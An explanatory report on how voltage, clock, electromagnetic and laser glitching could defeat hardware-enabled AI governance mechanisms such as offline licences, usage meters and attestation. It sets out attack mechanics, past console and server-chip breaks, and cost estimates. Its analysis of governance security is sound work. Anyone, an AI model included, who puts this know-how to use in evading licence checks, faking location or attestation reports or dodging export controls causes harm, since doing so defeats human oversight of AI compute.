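# Fault injection and glitching attacks as threats to chip-based AI governance

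## How can a brief electrical disturbance defeat a rule built into a chip?

Chip-based AI governance is a proposal to build rules about the use of artificial intelligence into the hardware that runs it. Developers train the largest AI models on clusters of specialised processors (AI chips), sometimes more than 100,000 of them, and a handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all of these chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function inside such a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including meters that count how much computing a chip has done, proofs of its location, and licences without which it stops working. Proponents hope these mechanisms would work even where law has little reach, such as on a chip smuggled across a border.

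An attacker can break a rule built into a chip by fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing the chip while it runs so that it computes something wrong in the attacker's favour. The cheapest form is the glitch, a very short disturbance of the chip's supply voltage or of the clock signal that paces its work. Research on fault injection is much older than AI governance. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), traces it to a 1975 paper on cosmic rays upsetting satellite circuits and a 1997 theoretical result showing that hardware faults could break encryption.

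### The rule: an offline licence

An offline licence is a signed permission, loaded into a chip without a network connection, that allows a limited amount of computing. Reports from the research organisations RAND and CNAS proposed the idea. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a version simple enough to install by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it.

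The design relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip checks the first signature at secure boot, before it checks any licence. The root of trust, a small part of the chip that runs first and holds its keys, lets firmware run only if the manufacturer's signature on it is valid. Current AI chips already have secure boot. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it for two generations of NVIDIA's products.

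The firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence, which is a small file giving a device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. It makes four tests:

- the device ID matches this chip
- the licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before
- the allowance is a sensible number (not negative, for example)
- the regulator's signature is valid

The chip does no computing without a licence that passes all four checks. If a licence passes, the firmware records its ID, so that nobody can use it twice, and adds its allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which is about eleven and a half days of work at a billion cycles a second. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for a chip that slows down instead of halting.

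### The attacker owns the chip

Most chip security protects the owner from somebody else, such as a thief or a malicious program. A HEM has to withstand the owner, who has both the strongest reason to break it and physical access to the chip. Some commercial products have faced the same problem. The chapter *Tamper Resistance* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* recounts the long contest between pay-TV companies and the pirates who cloned their subscriber cards, and a similar one over printer cartridges. Confidential computing, the feature that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, addresses part of the problem by shielding a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. But O'Gara and colleagues judge that the protected areas inside today's processors lack the physical security to withstand an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects.

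Anderson and Kuhn (1996) argued in *Tamper Resistance* that the critical question about any secure device is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to it, and they were most interested in opponents who can get many copies. A chip's owner may have both. Such an owner can ruin a few chips while learning and repeat failed attempts in private, often after just a restart, so even a low success rate can be enough. Liu and colleagues list a rate of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitching. If each attempt independently had that chance, fifty attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success, and three hundred would give better than 98%.

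Owners differ in how freely they can act, though. O'Gara and colleagues adopt the CNAS report's three categories of attacker: those who spend little and are very averse to discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not care who knows. Scale also matters, because glitching one chip on a bench is far from glitching a whole training cluster. Petrie worries most about attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

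### Why a dip in voltage stores a wrong value

A digital chip works in steps. Between two ticks of the clock, signals travel through logic gates, and at the tick, storage elements called flip-flops record whatever has arrived. A signal has to arrive a little early and hold still, for an interval that engineers call the set-up time. Liu and colleagues give the condition, here in words:

clock period > flip-flop delay + longest path delay + set-up time − clock skew

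The flip-flop delay is the time the sending flip-flop takes to output its value, and the skew is the difference between when the clock tick reaches each of the two flip-flops. If we ignore these two small terms, the clock period must exceed the path delay plus the set-up time.

Suppose the slowest path needs 0.85 nanoseconds, including set-up time, and the clock ticks every 1.00 ns, leaving 0.15 ns to spare. If a dip in the supply voltage slows the transistors so that everything on the path takes 25% longer, the path needs 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06 ns. The next tick then comes 0.06 ns too soon, and the flip-flop stores a wrong value. A clock glitch causes the same error by shortening one clock period to, say, 0.80 ns while the path still needs 0.85 ns.

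A shorter path that needs 0.60 ns would take 0.75 ns under the same dip and still produce the right result. A glitch can therefore corrupt a few values while the rest of the chip keeps running, which is useful to an attacker because a chip that crashed would do no unlicensed work.

The link between voltage and delay is standard circuit theory. For a simple gate with supply voltage V and transistor threshold Vt (the voltage at which the transistor turns on), the formula in Liu and colleagues makes the delay proportional to

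[2Vt/(V − Vt) + ln(3 − 4Vt/V)] / (V − Vt)

As V falls towards Vt, the denominators shrink and the delay rises steeply. With a textbook threshold of 0.3 volts, a fall from 1.00 to 0.89 volts lengthens the delay by about a quarter, so an 11% dip would be enough for the example above. These round numbers are illustrative, and margins vary between real chips.

The evidence for this mechanism is good for voltage and clock faults. Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2020), in *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, cite experiments in which faster clocks, clock glitches, low voltage, voltage glitches and heat all worked by breaking the set-up condition. Faults from electromagnetic pulses have two rival explanations, that the pulse makes signals arrive late or that it directly disturbs the flip-flop as it samples. Liu and colleagues report experiments in which both may have been at work. *On the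 Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023) adds that it is hard to establish exactly what caused any one successful fault. Researchers therefore tend to describe faults by their effect on the program.

### From a wrong value to a failed check

The effect on the program depends on where the wrong value lands. If it lands in the circuits that fetch or decode instructions, the processor may execute a different instruction or effectively skip one. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) notes that researchers have seen skipped instructions on several processor architectures and with several kinds of fault injection. Yuce and colleagues list other common effects, including branches that go the wrong way and corrupted loop counters. The error is usually temporary. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks*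 (2025) points out that a processor can skip a jump in one iteration of a loop and execute it correctly in the next.

Suppose an attacker submits a licence with a made-up signature. The firmware checks the signature and correctly finds it invalid. A branch instruction should then send the program to the routine that withholds computing. If a glitch makes the processor skip that branch, it runs the next instruction instead, which in a carelessly arranged program credits the meter. The attacker has succeeded without forging a valid signature or stealing a key. A stronger signature scheme would not have helped, because the fault affected the step that acts on the result of the check.

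This weakness also affects hardware checks unrelated to licences. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) examines a processor design that attaches bounds and permissions to every memory reference and checks them in hardware. If a fault suppresses the check but the memory access still goes ahead, that access is unprotected. The design cannot detect the omission because it keeps no record that a check took place.

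Other licensing steps are vulnerable in the same way. A fault in the comparison of licence IDs could let an old licence be reused, and a fault at the halt could keep the chip working after the meter reaches zero. If the meter were a plain 64-bit binary number, flipping the bit worth 2^60 could add more than a thousand times the allowance in Petrie's example. The extra allowance would last until the chip lost power, when his design discards any unused allowance. Secure boot is probably the most valuable target, since a single fault there could admit firmware with no licensing code. A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), lists voltage and laser glitching as ways to skip licence verification, and its design spreads the check over thousands of circuits partly for that reason.

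Anderson and Kuhn observed that an attacker cannot know in advance which glitch will cause which wrong instruction in which chip, though they thought that finding out by systematic search could be fairly simple.

If a chip holds its own private key, an attacker can also use faults against the cryptography itself. The classic case is RSA, a signature scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a public number N into two secret primes, p and q. To save time, many implementations compute a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and then combine them. If a fault corrupts the half for p, the faulty signature and the correct one still agree modulo q, so the greatest common divisor of their difference and N is q. An attacker who has the correct signature therefore needs only one faulty signature to recover the private key. The licence check is safe from this attack because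 the chip needs only the regulator's public key. However, proofs of location and attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, both depend on a private key in the chip.

### Access, cost and precision

The methods differ in how close the attacker must get to the chip and how precisely the attacker can aim the disturbance. In the table below, the prices come from Liu and colleagues, and most of the detail on access and precision comes from Yuce and colleagues.

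| Method | Access needed | Equipment cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | The chip's supply line | $50 to $600 | Whole chip, at a chosen moment |
| Clock glitch | An external clock input | $50 to $600 | Whole chip, at a chosen clock cycle |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A coil close to the chip; the package can stay on | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About a millimetre |
| Laser pulse | Exposed silicon, so the package must come off | $500 to over $50,000 | About a micrometre |
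| Fault triggered from software | Code running on the same machine | None | Voltage and frequency controls: low. Memory disturbance: down to single bits, in memory only |

These prices cover only tools, not the weeks of skilled work that a new target may take. Liu and colleagues also give success rates of about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and close to 100% for lasers, compared with 1.4% for glitches. Each rate comes from a separate experiment on a different target, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures, and none of the targets was an AI chip. The laser's advantage may be smaller on AI chips. A 2016 experiment could still flip individual bits in a chip with 45-nanometre features, with some limitations, but Petrie puts AI chips at manufacturing processes below 7 nanometres. Clock glitches are also limited, because a chip that generates its own clock has no clock pin to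 tamper with.

Software can trigger faults in two main ways. Modern processors let privileged software adjust their voltage and frequency to save energy, and a malicious driver can use those controls to push a processor core out of its safe range while it runs someone else's code. In the other method, called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip repeatedly until cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. By Petrie's test of scale, software-triggered faults could be more serious than laser attacks because a program can be copied to ten thousand machines for free, even though an owner who can tamper with the hardware directly may seem to have little need for them.

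### Neighbouring attacks, and grades of protection

Three other kinds of physical attack are often listed alongside glitching. In a side-channel attack, the attacker only takes measurements, inferring a secret from a chip's power use or emissions while it computes correctly. Probing means placing fine needles on the exposed circuit to read or inject signals. Circuit editing uses a focused ion beam to cut and reroute the wiring. An edit can remove a check permanently, whereas a glitch must succeed each time the check runs, but editing is slow, delicate and done one chip at a time. Anderson and Kuhn put the price of an ion-beam machine at several million dollars in 1996, but noted that attackers could rent time on one.

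*Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (Skorobogatov, 2011) sorts attacks by the damage they do. Invasive attacks, such as probing and circuit editing, leave traces or destroy the chip. Laser fault attacks are semi-invasive because the attacker removes the package but leaves the circuit intact. Glitches are non-invasive and normally leave no evidence.

That bears on what "tamper protection" can promise. O'Gara and colleagues use the following terms:

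- Tamper-proof: no relevant attacker has the means or the budget to tamper with the hardware.
- Tamper-resistant: tampering costs more than some relevant attackers can spend, but not all of them.
- Tamper-evident: tampering remains possible, but an inspector can see quickly and cheaply that it happened.
- Tamper-respondent: the hardware reacts to tampering it detects, for example by erasing its keys.

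Whether a chip is tamper-proof or only tamper-resistant depends on who is attacking. Petrie's 2025 paper takes a covert project with a billion dollars as its main adversary and a state working openly as a harder case. A chip could be tamper-proof against a smuggler but only tamper-resistant against either of those. The other two categories fit glitching awkwardly. A seal shows that somebody opened a case, but a disturbance sent through a supply line outside the seal leaves nothing for an inspector to find. A chip can erase its keys only if a sensor detects the glitch during the instant it lasts.

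## What have glitching attacks done to real security chips?

Games consoles, like chips with a HEM, have to withstand their own owners, and they provide the longest public record of glitching by owners.

### Getting past secure boot

Microsoft built the Xbox 360 to run only software the company had signed. The first start-up code sat in permanent memory inside the processor, fuses stopped owners from returning to older firmware, and the console encrypted its most privileged software in memory. Software-only attacks mostly failed, according to the hackers' own account, Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*. Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* reported their hardware attack in August 2011.

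The attack sent a pulse to the processor's reset line, so it is closely related to voltage and clock glitches but is neither. The pulse was too short to reset the processor, but it made a comparison of two different hashes (short fingerprints of a piece of software) come out as equal. The console then ran software that Microsoft had never signed.

An owner had to open the console and fit a small circuit board, which repeated the glitch at every start-up. Each console needed its own board. About 25% of tries succeeded, and an older console usually started within 30 seconds. Hackers worked around several of Microsoft's fixes before a final hardware revision ended the attack (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024, *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks*).

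The Nvidia Tegra X2 is an embedded processor that Tesla used in its Autopilot computers and Mercedes in its infotainment systems. Its root of trust is a boot ROM, start-up code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Nvidia left a loader in the ROM for its own testing, and this loader runs any code it receives without checking a signature. Fuses disable the loader in the chips that Nvidia sells, but Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues re-enabled it with a voltage glitch during the check of those fuses (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021).

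The researchers needed physical access and had to modify the circuit board. They first succeeded about eight hours into an automated search. After narrowing the search, they could repeat the result in under ten seconds, and usually in under two. At that speed, a hidden implant could glitch the chip at every start-up without much delay. They also read out the entire boot ROM and the keys that decrypt later firmware. Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable.

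### Stolen attestation keys

The most important case for governance involves AMD's Epyc processors, which run cloud servers. Each one contains the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core that serves as the root of trust. This core manages Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts each customer's virtual machine in memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it. It also signs the chip's attestation reports, so that customers know SEV is on.

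*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the boot ROM of AMD's Secure Processor. The ROM loads AMD's public key from a separate memory chip, compares the key's hash with a stored value, and then uses the key to check later firmware. The researchers substituted their own public key and glitched the supply voltage during the comparison. When the glitch worked, the ROM accepted their key, and firmware they had signed passed the check as if AMD had signed it.

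The attack required access to the server's motherboard and about $42 of equipment, small enough to leave inside the server's case. The equipment made about 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. The researchers tested one processor from each of three generations, Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. With the final settings, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded, and the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took less than four hours.

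By controlling the Secure Processor, the researchers could run altered firmware that ignores a customer's security policy and decrypts the virtual machine's memory. An attacker must repeat the glitch each time the server starts.

The attack also gave the researchers the chip's endorsement keys, the private keys behind its attestation reports. An attacker needs only one successful glitch to steal these keys and never has to touch the chip again. With the keys, the attacker can sign a report stating that some other machine, anywhere in the world, is a genuine AMD processor in good order. An attacker could buy a processor just for its keys. To prove they had the keys, the researchers signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone can check against public keys from AMD's servers.

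AMD had planned for stolen keys, but on the assumption that thieves would get them through faulty firmware. In SEV-SNP, the newest version of the feature that the researchers studied, the signing key depends on the version numbers of the chip's firmware. An update therefore produces a new key, and customers can refuse reports signed with an old one. The chip derives these keys from a secret of its own using a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. With a single version number, the scheme would be:

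secret for version v − 1 = hash(secret for version v)

Firmware that holds the secret for version 5 can compute the secrets for versions 4, 3 and below, but not for version 6. However, the ROM reads the version number from the firmware it is about to run, which the attacker has written if the glitch succeeded. The researchers set the number to the highest possible version, so the ROM gave them the secret at the top of the chain. From that secret they could compute the chip's keys for every version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

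Buhren and colleagues concluded that SEV's remote attestation was broken on all three generations. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about the attack.

With such a stolen key, the owner of an AI chip could sign false location reports on an ordinary computer, claiming the chip was in a permitted country while it trained a model elsewhere. If the regulator checks only that some genuine chip signed the report, the owner can use one stolen key to sign reports for any number of machines. If the regulator keeps a register and expects a separate report from every chip, the owner needs a key from each chip outside the permitted countries, and two machines reporting under one identity could reveal the theft.

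### Why a low success rate protects so little

A low success rate protects a chip only if each failure sets the attacker back substantially. On the AMD processors, a failed attempt took about three seconds. Because the boot ROM runs first, the attacker can reset the chip and try again immediately.

The average time to a success is the time per try divided by the chance of success. At one success in 1,000 tries and five seconds a try:

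5 seconds ÷ 0.001 = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes

If the tries are independent, the attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 693 tries, or 58 minutes, and a 99% chance after about 4,600 tries, or 6.4 hours.

The AMD measurements allow a rough check of this formula. At 3.14 seconds per attempt and the measured success rates, it predicts an average wait of 27 minutes for Zen 1 and 41 minutes for Zen 3. The reported waits were 13.5 and 46.5 minutes, so the predictions are only accurate to within about a factor of two. Buhren and colleagues warn that their successes were spread unevenly over time, so the success rate cannot give a reliable worst case.

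The speed of retries therefore matters as much as the reliability of the glitch. Bittner and colleagues would prefer a glitch that works 1% of the time and can be tried hundreds of times a second to one that works 10% of the time and can be tried three times a second. The less reliable glitch would succeed about twice a second at 200 tries a second, compared with about once every three seconds for the more reliable one.

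A limit on retries would greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. The Xbox 360 stopped after five failed start-ups, and if one glitch in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have only a 0.5% chance of succeeding within five tries. But a separate controller enforced the limit, and Microsoft had not signed that controller's firmware. The hackers altered it so that the console kept restarting until a glitch worked.

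The formula also leaves out the search for a working glitch. On the AMD processors, the first success took less than six hours in every case. The search can take much longer on a chip whose designers expected glitching.

### Chips designed to withstand glitches

The Xbox 360's designers had not planned for glitching, and the Tegra X2 lacked countermeasures that Nvidia seems to have known about. Two other chips had extensive defences.

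Raspberry Pi released the RP2350, a small processor for controlling devices, in August 2024. It has secure boot, circuits that halt the chip when they detect a glitch, and a coprocessor that adds random delays to make glitches harder to time. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. When nobody did, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries succeeded, and the Hextree team, which Raspberry Pi had commissioned to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack.

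All five attacks required physical access. Four used fault injection: two disturbed a supply voltage, one used a laser and one used electromagnetic pulses. The fifth read the memory with a focused ion beam. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacks started unverified firmware, bypassed signature checks and reactivated debugging ports that the chip's settings had disabled.

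One of the voltage attacks exploited a gap in an otherwise careful design. The code that accepts a restart command was protected against faults, but the function that carries out the restart was not, because it was written as if its inputs were already safe. Skipping one instruction in that function was enough to start unsigned code, though Marius Muench took several months to discover this.

The glitch detectors helped less than Raspberry Pi had hoped. At their most sensitive setting they caught many voltage glitches, but Hextree found that enough went undetected to keep an attack feasible. Electromagnetic pulses could act on such a small area that the detectors did not react. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs. Chaos Computer Club's talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*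 covers two of the attacks and the fixes in a newer revision of the chip.

The Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, lasted far longer. Its root of trust is a security processor inside a custom AMD chip. RE//verse's conference talk abstract *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes a boot ROM with random stalls and layers of redundant checks, meant to withstand several targeted glitches from a persistent attacker. In 2024, Harrison and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet produced an add-on board to break it.

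Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's security with two voltage glitches in a single start-up. The first kept the chip from turning on its memory protection, and the second made the processor jump to code he had supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts each glitch's success rate at about 1%, so both would succeed about once in 10,000 tries. At five seconds a try, that would take about 14 hours on average. Finding reliable settings took millions of additional runs.

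The attack on the Xbox One gives full control before the console has checked any signature. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports Gaasedelen's statement that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in the silicon. The flaw affects early versions of the console.

The Xbox One's defences arguably worked, since they held for twelve years, which is probably longer than most AI chips stay worth running. But Microsoft chose a level of protection meant to stop people who wanted free games. Harrison and colleagues report that the company did not worry about tampering inside the chip because such tampering costs more than several video games. A cluster of AI chips is worth vastly more than that, and its owner could assign a whole team to the attack.

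### What one success is worth on the next chip

These attacks had three kinds of outcome, which differ in how much work remains for an attacker who wants to break another chip.

| What the attacker gains | Example | What the next chip requires |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass that ends when the chip restarts | Unsigned software on the Xbox 360; altered firmware on AMD processors | Its own glitching hardware, and a new glitch at every start-up |
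| A key that belongs to one chip | AMD endorsement keys | One successful glitch on that chip |
| A secret or flaw that all the chips share | The contents of Nvidia's Tegra boot ROMs | Almost nothing, if the attacker can exploit it through software |

The Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch and the predecessor of the X2, is the clearest example of a shared flaw. Bittner and colleagues recount that hackers used voltage glitches to read out its boot ROM and then found an ordinary programming error in the code. That error let them run unauthorised software without further glitching. Neither Nintendo nor Nvidia could correct the ROM in consoles already sold.

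The X2's boot ROM may hold shared secrets as well. An Nvidia patent and some published source code suggest that it contains up to 63 keys for protecting data during manufacturing, one for each equipment maker. Nobody can replace those keys in a finished chip.

Even when devices share a flaw, an attacker may still have to attack each one separately. Every early Xbox One has the same weakness, and once somebody has decrypted a piece of its software, anyone can read the result. But running unsigned code on another console still requires glitching that console.

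No glitch can let an attacker issue valid offline licences for every chip, because the chip holds only the regulator's public key. The greater danger is a software flaw like the Tegra X1's, which somebody could find by glitching one chip and then use on all of them. Without such a flaw, owners would have to attack their chips one by one, and the expense of doing that to thousands of chips is central to the RAND and CNAS assessments.

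### What carries over to data-centre AI chips

None of these targets was a data-centre AI chip, so their success rates are weak evidence of what an attacker would achieve on one. But like these targets, Nvidia's data-centre chips depend on secure boot and attestation. The AMD case shows that size and complexity alone do not protect a server processor from a cheap glitching attack.

The evidence on Nvidia's hardware is mostly old. The Tegra X2 dates from 2016, and Nvidia told Bittner and colleagues that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The company has also patented a circuit that detects a glitch on one of a chip's power supplies by monitoring that supply from another. But *FATCAT* (2026) induced electromagnetic faults in Nvidia's Jetson Orin and Thor embedded platforms.

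The Tegra and AMD results suggest that a skilled team with a few sample chips could cheaply break an AI chip's root of trust if it had no specific protection against glitching. Protected hardware has lasted anywhere from a few months, for the RP2350 under a public challenge, to twelve years, for the Xbox One. Attackers also have other physical methods, such as TEE.fail (2025), which attacks attestation without using a glitch.

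## How do RAND, CNAS and later studies weigh physical attacks?

In January 2024, RAND and CNAS each published a report on using AI chips to enforce rules about AI. Both found that current chips already had many of the necessary features but doubted that those features would withstand an owner who attacked the hardware. Later writers disagree mainly about how much that matters.

### RAND's two mechanisms

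In RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues looked for technical features that could justify exempting some chips from US export controls. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they analysed threats to hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), possible attacks and countermeasures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the two mechanisms they proposed.

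Under offline licensing, a chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that unlocks features of a processor.

The other, called the "fixed set", limits networking instead of computing. A chip could exchange data at full speed with a preauthorised group of chips but only slowly with any others, so an owner could not join many small groups into a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. This limit may be losing its value even if nobody tampers with the chip. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

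RAND's main finding on physical security is that the secure boot, attestation and keys fused in at manufacture on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". These features let cloud companies serve many customers on shared machines. RAND called for more research into whether a HEM could stay secure in an adversary's possession.

The H100 also has counters that track its operations, memory accesses and power use, and RAND suggested that a licence could set maximum values for them. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. An attacker who glitched secure boot and loaded altered firmware could probably make such a meter report any value they chose.

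### CNAS's staged plan

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip. The module would let the chip work only with up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. Owners would therefore have to install fixes for known software flaws, but no update could fix a flaw in the permanent start-up code, like the one in Nvidia's Tegra X1.

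CNAS says companies do not usually design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. How much more protection a chip needs depends on where it will be used, and CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. These correspond to the three kinds of attacker that O'Gara and colleagues adopted.

The plan has three stages. Chip companies could first add a basic operating licence to exported chips through a firmware update, as an extra precaution for sales to places where diversion is likely. They would then make chips tamper-evident, which CNAS thinks could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later generations would become more tamper-proof, so that inspections mattered less. Tamper-evidence would help less against glitching, which normally leaves no evidence.

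CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to achieve adequate hardware security. Ansari notes that the CNAS researchers allowed another 4 years for the chips to spread widely enough. If work had begun when the report came out, protected chips would have been widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032. Even these dates may be optimistic, because CNAS expected moderate effort to close most of the gaps, whereas Ansari cites a later study by Barnett and colleagues that rates on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because nobody had built a working prototype.

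CNAS recommended that the US government pay outsiders to attack these mechanisms before anyone relied on them, starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the hardware security of existing AI chips. Raspberry Pi's contest suggests that such a prize would be worth the money. Export licences could then depend on which security features a chip had. In a December 2024 primer, CNAS (2024) proposed a related incentive, exempting chips with a defined set of features from new export restrictions.

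### What a successful fault would do to each mechanism

The damage from bypassing a licence check depends on how long one successful glitch lasts. Under RAND's scheme, a bypass would make an unlicensed chip a hundred times faster. But suppose the firmware refused any licence larger than the one in Petrie's example, which lasts about eleven and a half days. An attacker who had to glitch every licence check would need about 32 successes a year on each chip, or more than 860 a day across 10,000 chips. If the attacker could glitch secure boot instead, one success per chip would be enough until the next restart.

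A false meter reading is easier to check from outside. Ansari describes how inspectors can roughly estimate a data centre's computing from its electricity use. If a cluster reported a tenth of its real usage, its power bill would probably reveal the discrepancy, but an owner who under-reported by a few per cent might well go undetected. A regulator can only make this check if it can see the power data.

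Losing attestation would do the most damage, because a remote regulator depends on it to know whether the other mechanisms still work. Someone who steals a chip's attestation key, as researchers did with AMD's server processors, can disable the licence check and the meter and still report that both are intact.

Location proofs depend on the same kind of key. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a cryptographic challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

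Glitching cannot make a signal travel faster, but the test locates whatever machine holds the key, so an attacker with a stolen key could answer from a computer near the server. Ansari considers the method harder to fool than satellite positioning and treats large-scale spoofing as a theoretical concern. This assessment seems too reassuring for a chip whose key an attacker can extract with cheap equipment.

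The fixed set may resist isolated attacks better. If both chips in a connection enforce the limit, an attacker gains little by breaking one of them and would have to break every chip in the intended cluster. No such restriction exists yet, so its resistance would depend on how a company built it.

### Does a mechanism have to be near perfect?

The security researcher Chris Rohlf read both reports soon after they appeared and doubted that the mechanisms would last. Rohlf (2024) compares the mechanisms to digital rights management, which publishers use to stop people copying films and games, and argues that an implementation "must be near perfect to provide long term value". A state can buy many chips to practise on and may also try to steal the source code. Once somebody finds a flaw, the manufacturer will struggle to fix it on hardware that an adversary controls.

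CNAS cited the Secure Enclave, which protects keys in Apple's iPhones and has largely resisted attacks, as an encouraging precedent. Rohlf replies that defeating export controls is worth far more than unlocking a phone, so attackers will invest far more in it.

He also requires that attacking each additional chip cost at least as much as attacking the previous one. A programming error shared by every chip fails this requirement, because an attacker who finds it once can exploit it on all of them. A chip would do better if its key came from a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny random differences between chips, because an attacker would have to extract each key separately. Rohlf thinks physical attacks, including fault injection, are usually not too difficult for a state.

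Ansari sets a lower standard and divides attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting. Ansari expects them to look mostly for flaws in software and licensing logic, which secure boot and signed firmware can largely address.
- Well-funded groups outside government, working where the law is weak. Glitching a licence check or a usage counter is within their reach, using tools they can buy.
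- States with specialised chip laboratories, which can edit circuits and reverse-engineer whole designs. They could also plant a backdoor during manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

On this view, protection is good enough if it makes evasion more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers and detectable for the third. Ansari compares this aim to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to ensure that nuclear cheating leaves evidence, though they do not make it impossible.

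The tiers are useful, but they probably understate what commercial firms could do with glitching, because the equipment is cheap. A company is more likely to be deterred by the risk of prosecution or of losing its supplier than by the difficulty of the attack.

Detection also deters only attackers who care about being caught. A covertly adversarial state, in CNAS's terms, cares because it wants to appear to honour a treaty. A state that has openly rejected the rules would lose little if inspectors found evidence of tampering, and it might not admit them at all.

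The comparison with compliance is also hard to apply to buyers under an export ban, who have no lawful way to comply. A company that can comply by paying a fee or filing a report will not spend much to avoid it, so modest protection may be enough. But a banned buyer who doesn't break the chip must do without it or find computing elsewhere, so an attack is worth paying for up to the full value of a working chip.

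### What an attack costs per chip

A simple formula helps to test both positions:

cost per chip = fixed cost ÷ number of chips + extra cost of each chip

The fixed cost covers research, laboratory equipment and sample chips, and the extra cost covers labour, parts and losses for each chip. The table gives only the fixed cost, for a small effort and for the billion-dollar project that Petrie takes as his main adversary.

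| Chips attacked | $10 million effort | $1 billion effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $1,000 |

Suppose a chip sells for $40,000, roughly what leading data-centre chips have cost in recent years. A billion-dollar attack would then more than triple the cost of a 10,000-chip cluster but add only a quarter to the cost of a 100,000-chip one. For a cluster of 25,000 chips, the attack would cost as much as the chips.

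Even the largest number in the table is plausible. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. No single buyer owns all of these chips, but whoever develops an attack can sell it to the other owners.

A high fixed cost therefore protects small numbers of chips much better than large ones, which supports Rohlf's condition. Only the added cost per chip stays the same however many chips the attacker has.

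But a cost that recurs with every chip won't deter attackers if it is small. The AMD attack required about $42 of equipment and less than four hours of preparation on the newest machine. At $100 an hour for a technician, that comes to about $440 a chip, or 1.1% of the price of our $40,000 chip. Attacking 10,000 chips would cost $4.4 million and take about 20 person-years. An AI chip might be harder to reach and to keep running reliably in a cluster, so the real cost could be several times higher, but even that might not deter anyone.

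Ruined chips can cost an attacker more than labour. If an attack ruined one chip in five, the attacker would have to buy 1.25 chips for every one that worked, adding $10,000 to the cost of each working chip. This is one reason to fear glitching more than methods that require opening the package, which risks ruining the chip.

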